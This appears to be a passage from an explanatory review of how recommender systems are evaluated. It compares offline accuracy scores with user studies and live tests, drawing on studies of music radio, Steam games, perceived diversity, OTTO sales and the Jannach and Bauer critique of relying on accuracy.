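The order of the four measures agrees with what Ludewig and Jannach concluded, but even precision predicted listeners' ranking poorly. With five methods, only a perfect correlation of 1 or −1 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the negative value for MRR does not prove that a higher MRR produces worse radio. The value is still awkward, because the researchers had tuned the algorithms to maximise MRR.

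The offline measures also ranked algorithms differently in a larger comparison of 12 algorithms by Ludewig and colleagues. They tested gru4rec and a variant of s-knn on 30Music, a collection of listening logs from Last.fm. On this dataset, gru4rec had about twice the MRR of the s-knn variant (0.237 against 0.116) but little more than half its precision (0.062 against 0.109).

### Why the most "liked" tracks made the worst station

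The station based on association rules had the second-highest precision and collected the most "likes", 6.48 per user. Yet participants gave it the lowest average rating on most questions, including how well it suited their taste and whether they would use it again. They also gave its individual tracks the lowest average rating.

The distribution of these ratings helps to explain the contradiction. The most common rating for a track chosen by association rules was 1, the lowest possible, while for each of the other methods it was 7. Association rules apparently mixed tracks that people enjoyed with many that they strongly disliked. Counting "likes" leaves out the disliked tracks. If a listener presses the button for six of 16 tracks, the count is six whether the other ten were acceptable or unbearable. Ludewig and Jannach warned that "likes" can mislead researchers who use them to optimise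 or evaluate algorithms.

Precision has the same limitation, because it penalizes a dreadful choice no more than a harmless one. In this experiment, precision and "likes" ranked the five methods in the same order except for the top two, which were swapped (a rank correlation of 0.9). Offline precision thus came close to predicting which buttons people would press, but was much less informative about what they thought of the station.

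Popularity may have contributed to this. Association rules and CAGH recommended the most popular tracks on average, and the number of "likes" a playlist received correlated at 0.89 with the popularity of its tracks. A well-known song is likely to appear in recorded playlists, and people may press "like" when they recognise it, even if it interrupts the mood of the session.

It is hard to say how much familiarity influenced the ratings, because the published figures are puzzling. Ludewig and Jannach report that participants knew between 7.0% (Spotify) and 10.8% (CAGH) of the tracks. Nearly 90% of CAGH's tracks would then have been new to people who generally liked what they heard, yet the most common answer to the question about discovery was 1, the lowest. The figures may be numbers of tracks instead of percentages. With about 16 tracks per person, they would correspond to 44% for Spotify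 and 68% for CAGH, which seems more plausible for popular music. The share of known tracks had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the match ratings, higher than that of any offline measure, so familiarity may have affected the ratings. It cannot fully explain them, since Spotify's tracks were the least known but came third for matching the playlist.

### Spotify's low precision and the value of discovery

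Listeners ranked Spotify's station third, and their intention to use the system again was about as high as for s-knn and CAGH. A researcher who saw only the offline results would have dismissed Spotify, because its precision was 0.009, meaning that fewer than one in 100 of its recommendations appeared in the rest of the recorded playlist.

The radio study helps to interpret the low precision of The Echo Nest, a subsidiary of Spotify, in the 2016 offline test. Jannach and colleagues had also found that The Echo Nest recommended less popular tracks than the playlists' creators chose, while the academic methods tended to recommend more popular ones. The radio study involved a later service and a different dataset, so it does not establish how good The Echo Nest was, but it shows that a commercial recommender can do very badly at reproducing recorded playlists and still satisfy people.

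Ludewig and Jannach attributed Spotify's appeal to discovery. Its listeners agreed more strongly than the other groups that they had found unknown tracks they liked, with an average of 5.22 against 4.29 for the next best method. The conference paper reports these differences as significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), while the later article reports them as significant at p < 0.05. The median answer, however, was higher for association rules (6) than for Spotify (5). At least half of the people who heard recommendations from association rules therefore answered 6 or higher, but very low answers from others pulled the average down, so Spotify seems to have helped people discover music more consistently.

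The playlist-building experiment from 2019 provides further evidence that people value discovery. Among participants who used recommendations, 55% said the list contained interesting tracks they had not known, compared with 20% of those who looked at the list but used none of it. Some of the difference may come from people paying closer attention to a list they were using.

The idea that discovery made up for weaknesses elsewhere is a hypothesis, as the later article acknowledges. The researchers did not test whether the participants who discovered more were also the ones who wanted to return. The conference paper's summary also overstates the result by reporting no differences in the intention to reuse or recommend the system. In the detailed results, only the three leading methods, s-knn, CAGH and Spotify, were close together. Association rules did significantly worse than all three on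 all four questions about these intentions, and gru4rec did worse than s-knn and CAGH on two.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to Spotify. Removing tracks outside the dataset gave all methods the same catalogue, but it may have discarded some of Spotify's best suggestions, particularly obscure ones. The offline test also favoured the other four methods, which had learned from playlists in the same collection. Spotify's recommendations in the study were made without the listening history that its app could use, so the participants' answers are weak evidence of the quality of the full service.

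Participants listened for an average of only 5.5 minutes in total, or about 20 seconds per track, and Mechanical Turk workers were paid to take part. A stated intention to return after so little listening is a poor guide to whether people would keep using a service for months. Ludewig and Jannach nevertheless suggested that factors other than accuracy can decide a system's long-term adoption. They may well be right, but testing this would take a much longer experiment.

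Such an experiment would now be harder to set up with Spotify. Spotify announced in *Introducing some changes to our Web API* (2024) that new applications can no longer request its recommendations, or get 30-second previews when they request several tracks at once. The radio station and both playlist-building experiments depended on those recommendations.

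## The argument against relying on accuracy scores, and later tests of it, 2020 to 2026

Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, criticised recommender research in general for depending too much on accuracy scores. The McNamara fallacy means making decisions only by quantitative measures, especially those that are easy to take. The name refers to Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense who reputedly relied too much on such measures during the Vietnam War. The argument runs as follows:

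- Most researchers judge algorithms by their accuracy in offline tests, largely because accuracy is easy to measure.
- Higher accuracy does not reliably make a better recommender system.
- Researchers should therefore measure how recommenders affect people and organisations.

### Why researchers rely on accuracy

Jannach and Bauer examined 117 papers on recommender systems from the 2018 and 2019 editions of AAAI and IJCAI, two large conferences on artificial intelligence. Over 92% of the papers relied only on offline experiments. At RecSys, the field's own conference, which invites research on users, almost three quarters did. Some of these papers may have measured other qualities offline, such as diversity, so the share that relied on accuracy alone may be lower.

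To explain why researchers prefer offline tests, Jannach and Bauer drew on conversations with colleagues, who knew the limitations but said that user studies were difficult or required a real system. They also thought that offline papers could be easier to publish, because reviewers rarely question a standard procedure. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) describe similar experiences in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, a critical essay on the field. Reviewers had objected to their research on users because it did not show an improved algorithm. This evidence is anecdotal, but the explanation is plausible.

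### Whether higher accuracy makes a better system

Jannach and Bauer argue that a correct prediction can still be useless, though they concede that predicting relevance is "without a doubt, an important ingredient" of a successful recommender. If a shop recommends something a customer was about to buy anyway, the shop gains nothing and misses the chance to sell something else. Usefulness also depends on timing. A customer who has just started looking at cameras may want to see alternatives, while one who has almost decided may be more interested in a camera bag.

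Jannach and Bauer make this claim in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that higher accuracy does not necessarily lead to a better system, which a single counterexample would prove. The stronger form, for which they cite eight works, is that offline results are "not indicative" of how well an algorithm works in practice. If so, offline results would be nearly worthless for choosing an algorithm.

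One of the eight is *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms* by Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016). They ran an offline test and an online study with the same people, and the two rankings of the algorithms clearly contradicted each other. Differences between groups of people can't explain this contradiction, as they could in the 2015 movie study, where the offline ratings came from MovieLens users and the opinions from Mechanical Turk workers.

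At least one of the other works, a 2015 description of Netflix's recommender by two of the company's executives, gives offline tests more credit. According to Jannach and Lerche's summary in *Offline Performance vs. Subjective Quality Experience* (2017), offline experiments helped Netflix find promising methods, but the company needed live tests to identify the best ones. This supports the weaker claim that accuracy is not enough, but not the stronger one.

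Jannach and Bauer don't include the 2017 next-track study among the eight works, but they cite it later in the article as one of the few studies of how different algorithms affect users' perceptions. They don't mention that several offline results had held up with listeners. They cite the radio study as an example of an algorithm that satisfied people despite extremely low offline accuracy. They don't cite the 2015 movie study, although its participants' ranking was nearly the reverse of the offline one.

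They also left out the video game study by Jannach and Lerche, which compared offline accuracy with users' opinions directly. The researchers collected data on 5,184 users of Steam, an online game store, and tested how well algorithms predicted which games these people owned. They then showed four lists of six games to each of 97 participants, who ranked the lists by how much they liked them. The lists came from these methods:

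- GBPR is a version of BPR, the ranking method from the movie study, that also takes into account groups of users who bought the same games.
- The hybrid gives equal weight to GBPR and to how well a game's tags match those of the user's games.
- BPR++ is another version of BPR that uses tags. The researchers adjusted it to recommend fewer popular games.
- SimilarGames combines the store's "more like this" lists for all the games a user owns.

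The best list received four points from each participant and the worst received one:

| Method | Offline precision | Total points | Points per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBPR | 0.206 | 239 | 2.46 |
| Hybrid | 0.189 | 252 | 2.60 |
| BPR++ | 0.166 | 224 | 2.31 |
| SimilarGames | 0.092 | 255 | 2.63 |

SimilarGames had less than half of GBPR's precision but did at least as well with participants. It was even less precise offline than a list of best-selling games (0.104). However, all four methods scored close to 2.5 points, the average expected if participants had ranked the lists at random, and only the difference between SimilarGames and BPR++ was statistically significant. Participants also gave all four lists similar ratings, between 3.5 and 4 out of 7, for how well they matched their preferences. The study therefore shows that a method can be much more precise offline without doing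 better with users, but it does not show that users prefer less accurate methods.

How the researchers produced the lists may have hidden some differences. Retraining the algorithms for every participant would have taken too long, so they gave each participant the recommendations for the Steam user with the most similar collection. In an offline check, this shortcut lowered the methods' accuracy but did not change their ranking. One participant who mostly owned single-player games was shown only online multiplayer games.

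### What Jannach and Bauer want researchers to measure

Jannach and Bauer recommend starting with the purpose of a recommender and choosing measures that fit it. In their example, a music service wants to stay profitable by keeping its subscribers. Its recommender is meant to get them to use the service more by mixing familiar and new music they are likely to enjoy. Researchers can test accuracy and novelty offline. They then need a user study to find out whether people adopt the recommendations and would use the system again, and a live test to find out whether people listen for longer.

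Live tests can also use misleading measures. A service can increase clicks with sensational headlines or popular items without gaining anything in the long run. Company reports often include little information about the older system or whether the results were statistically significant. Jannach and Bauer cite a survey in which reported increases in sales ranged from about 1% to over 500%. They think the range is so wide mainly because some companies had improved an existing recommender while others had none before.

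Jannach and Bauer suggest keeping offline tests but using them to study how algorithms behave, for example whether they favour popular items, and adding measures such as diversity and novelty. But researchers would first have to show that these measures correspond to what people perceive, and Jannach and Bauer found little or no evidence of this for most of them.

### Computed and perceived diversity

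The 2015 movie study had already raised doubts about the usual diversity measure, intra-list similarity. This is the average similarity of all pairs of items in a list, so a lower value means more diversity. For example, a list of three movies whose pairs have similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 has an intra-list similarity of 0.4. Jannach and colleagues calculated similarity from the words in the movies' descriptions. By this measure, the content-based method produced the least diverse lists, but participants thought its lists were diverse.

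The result depends on how the researcher calculates the similarity of two items. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-list similarity and human diversity perceptions of recommendations*, tested different versions in four studies with 531 Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant saw three lists of seven movies or recipes and said how far they agreed that each list was diverse, from 1 to 5. Two of the studies calculated similarity from patterns in past ratings, and two used information about the items themselves. The table shows the average answers for lists that the formula rated as having low, medium or high similarity:

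| Items and basis of similarity | Participants | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, rating patterns | 223 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 3.17 |
| Recipes, rating patterns | 195 | 4.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |
| Movies, genres | 55 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Recipes, ingredients and instructions | 58 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.46 |

Intra-list similarity based on rating patterns reflected the diversity participants perceived in movie lists, but not in recipe lists. Measures based on ingredients and instructions reflected perceived diversity for recipes, while the differences for movie genres were not statistically significant. Participants named genre most often when explaining how they had judged the movies, so asking people what matters to them doesn't guarantee a good measure. Jesse and colleagues concluded that intra-list similarity can be a good proxy for perceived diversity, but that researchers must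 validate each version for its intended use.

Even the successful versions matched perceived diversity only roughly. Participants noticed when a list was very uniform, but they did not distinguish between low and medium similarity. In the larger movie study, the correlation between computed similarity and perceived diversity was −0.39. One list in that study contained only *Batman* movies, which probably strengthened the correlation.

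The failures are also less certain than they appear. The genre study had only 55 participants, and its results were in the expected direction. Each level of similarity had only one list, so a different choice of movies or recipes might have changed the outcome. The researchers did not retest the version based on movie descriptions, so the 2015 mismatch remains unexplained.

### Less familiar music and satisfaction

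Jannach and Bauer had suggested that helping people discover new music could make up for low accuracy. In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* (2024), Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues studied how discovery affects satisfaction. Forty Spotify users each received three lists of 25 songs and chose five songs from each for their own playlists. One list came from a standard algorithm. The other two came from reordering a longer list from the same algorithm, one to match the mix of popular and obscure songs in the person's own listening and the other to promote obscure songs.

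In the list that promoted obscure songs, about 81% of the songs belonged to the least popular category, which was absent from the standard list. Participants noticed the difference, but they were not significantly less satisfied.

A statistical model of the questionnaire answers suggests an explanation. People who were more familiar with the songs thought the recommendations were better, but also felt they had discovered less. A stronger sense of discovery was strongly associated with higher perceived quality and satisfaction. Unfamiliar songs could therefore reduce satisfaction because they were unfamiliar and increase it through discovery, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

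This result is more complicated than the familiarity effect in the 2015 study, and the task may explain some of the difference. Ungruh and colleagues asked people to look for songs to add to their playlists, which makes discovery valuable, and let them listen before judging. None of the 40 participants had mainstream tastes by the researchers' definition. With so few people, the study could also have missed a moderate loss of satisfaction.

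The study is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because the researchers did not report how accurate the three lists were. But promoting obscure songs usually lowers offline accuracy, so an offline test would probably have favoured the standard list.

### Offline measures that predicted sales

The best evidence in favour of offline measures comes from OTTO, a large German online shop. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained a single model that could give more weight to predicting either customers' clicks or their orders. They calculated offline scores for five settings and tested them on live customers for two weeks. The experiment covered about 26.5 million impressions, or occasions on which customers saw recommendations.

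They used three offline measures:

- Recall is the share of recorded clicks for which the clicked product was among the model's top 20.
- Order density is the share of these correctly predicted clicks that led to an order.
- The product of the two is the share of all recorded clicks that the model predicted correctly and that led to an order.

Suppose the test data contain 1,000 clicks. If the model predicts 400 of them and 20 of those led to an order, recall is 0.4, order density is 0.05 and their product is 0.02.

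In the live test, customers clicked on recommendations about 0.9% more often when recall was 1% higher. Higher order density predicted that more of the clicks would lead to a purchase, and a higher product of recall and order density predicted more units sold.

Each 1% increase in recall was also associated with 0.2% fewer purchases per click. Combined with the 0.9% increase in clicks, this implies about 0.7% more purchases overall, and the settings with higher recall did sell more units. Anyone who judged the settings by purchases per click alone would have wrongly concluded that greater accuracy made the recommender worse.

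These results contradict the claim that offline scores do not indicate success in practice, at least for this shop. They are weaker evidence about the comparisons in most research papers, because Wilm and Normann tested five settings of one model rather than five algorithms. Recall rose across these settings as order density fell, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. It also measured only immediate sales, not whether customers were happy with their purchases or came back.

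### Comparing offline tests with more complete data

Most academics cannot test their measures on a live shop. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, looked for a substitute in two unusually complete datasets. Ordinary logs contain people's reactions to only a few items, but in these datasets people had reacted to many or nearly all of the items they could have been recommended.

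The movie data came from 51 MovieLens users, who had said how interested they were in watching a large pool of recommended movies. The short-video data came from the Chinese platform Kuaishou and showed how much of each video people had watched. It covered 99.6% of the possible pairings of 1,411 people with 3,327 videos. The researchers ranked about 100 versions of common algorithms on each dataset, once with ordinary offline tests and once with the more complete data.

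To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of algorithms:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. At 0, half of the pairs are in the same order in both, which is no better than chance.

For lists of 100 movies, the highest value was 0.43, so the two rankings agreed on about 72% of pairs. For lists of ten, which are closer to what people see, the highest value was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. For short videos, every value was negative, from −0.17 to −0.59. In the worst case, the ordinary test put only about 20% of pairs in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

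Changing the offline test did not solve the problem, and Parajuli and colleagues concluded that no offline design is best everywhere. For movies, having the algorithms choose from the whole catalogue worked best for long lists, but having them choose from a random selection weighted towards popular movies worked slightly better for short ones. For short videos, it mattered more how much of a video someone had to watch for it to count as relevant.

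The negative values for short videos may partly reflect problems with the data or the experiment. The researchers treated viewing time as a rating and, unlike with movies, could not train the algorithms on earlier data and test them on later data. They did not test how much either factor contributed. People may also watch a short video to the end without enjoying it much, so even complete viewing data are an imperfect record of preferences.

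The movie results partly conflict with the 2015 study. BiasedSVD best matched people's stated interests in 2026, but it ranked no higher than 23rd in any ordinary offline test. It is closely related to Funk-SVD, whose recommendations the Mechanical Turk workers had rated poorly. The 2026 judgments came from active MovieLens users, who may have been more open to obscure movies and had probably rated many more than the 15 required in 2015. An algorithm's success with people may therefore depend on who they are and how much data it has on them, as well as on its accuracy.

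### How much research practice has changed

Offline tests still dominate. *Calibrated Recommendations*, a 2025 survey that Jannach wrote with Diego Corrêa da Silva, put their share at 88%, slightly below the 92% that Jannach and Bauer had found. The difference is not evidence of progress, because the survey covers 53 papers on a single topic, and most of its period, 2018 to 2025, overlaps with or closely follows the years of the earlier count.

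Said and colleagues also think that standard practice has changed little. They cite a review of research on recommender evaluation from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% of papers used only one measure and over 70% used three or fewer. They write that newer projects, including Informfully and POPROX, make it easier for academics to test recommenders with real users, but that researchers have yet to adopt such resources consistently. Ekstrand is one of POPROX's developers.
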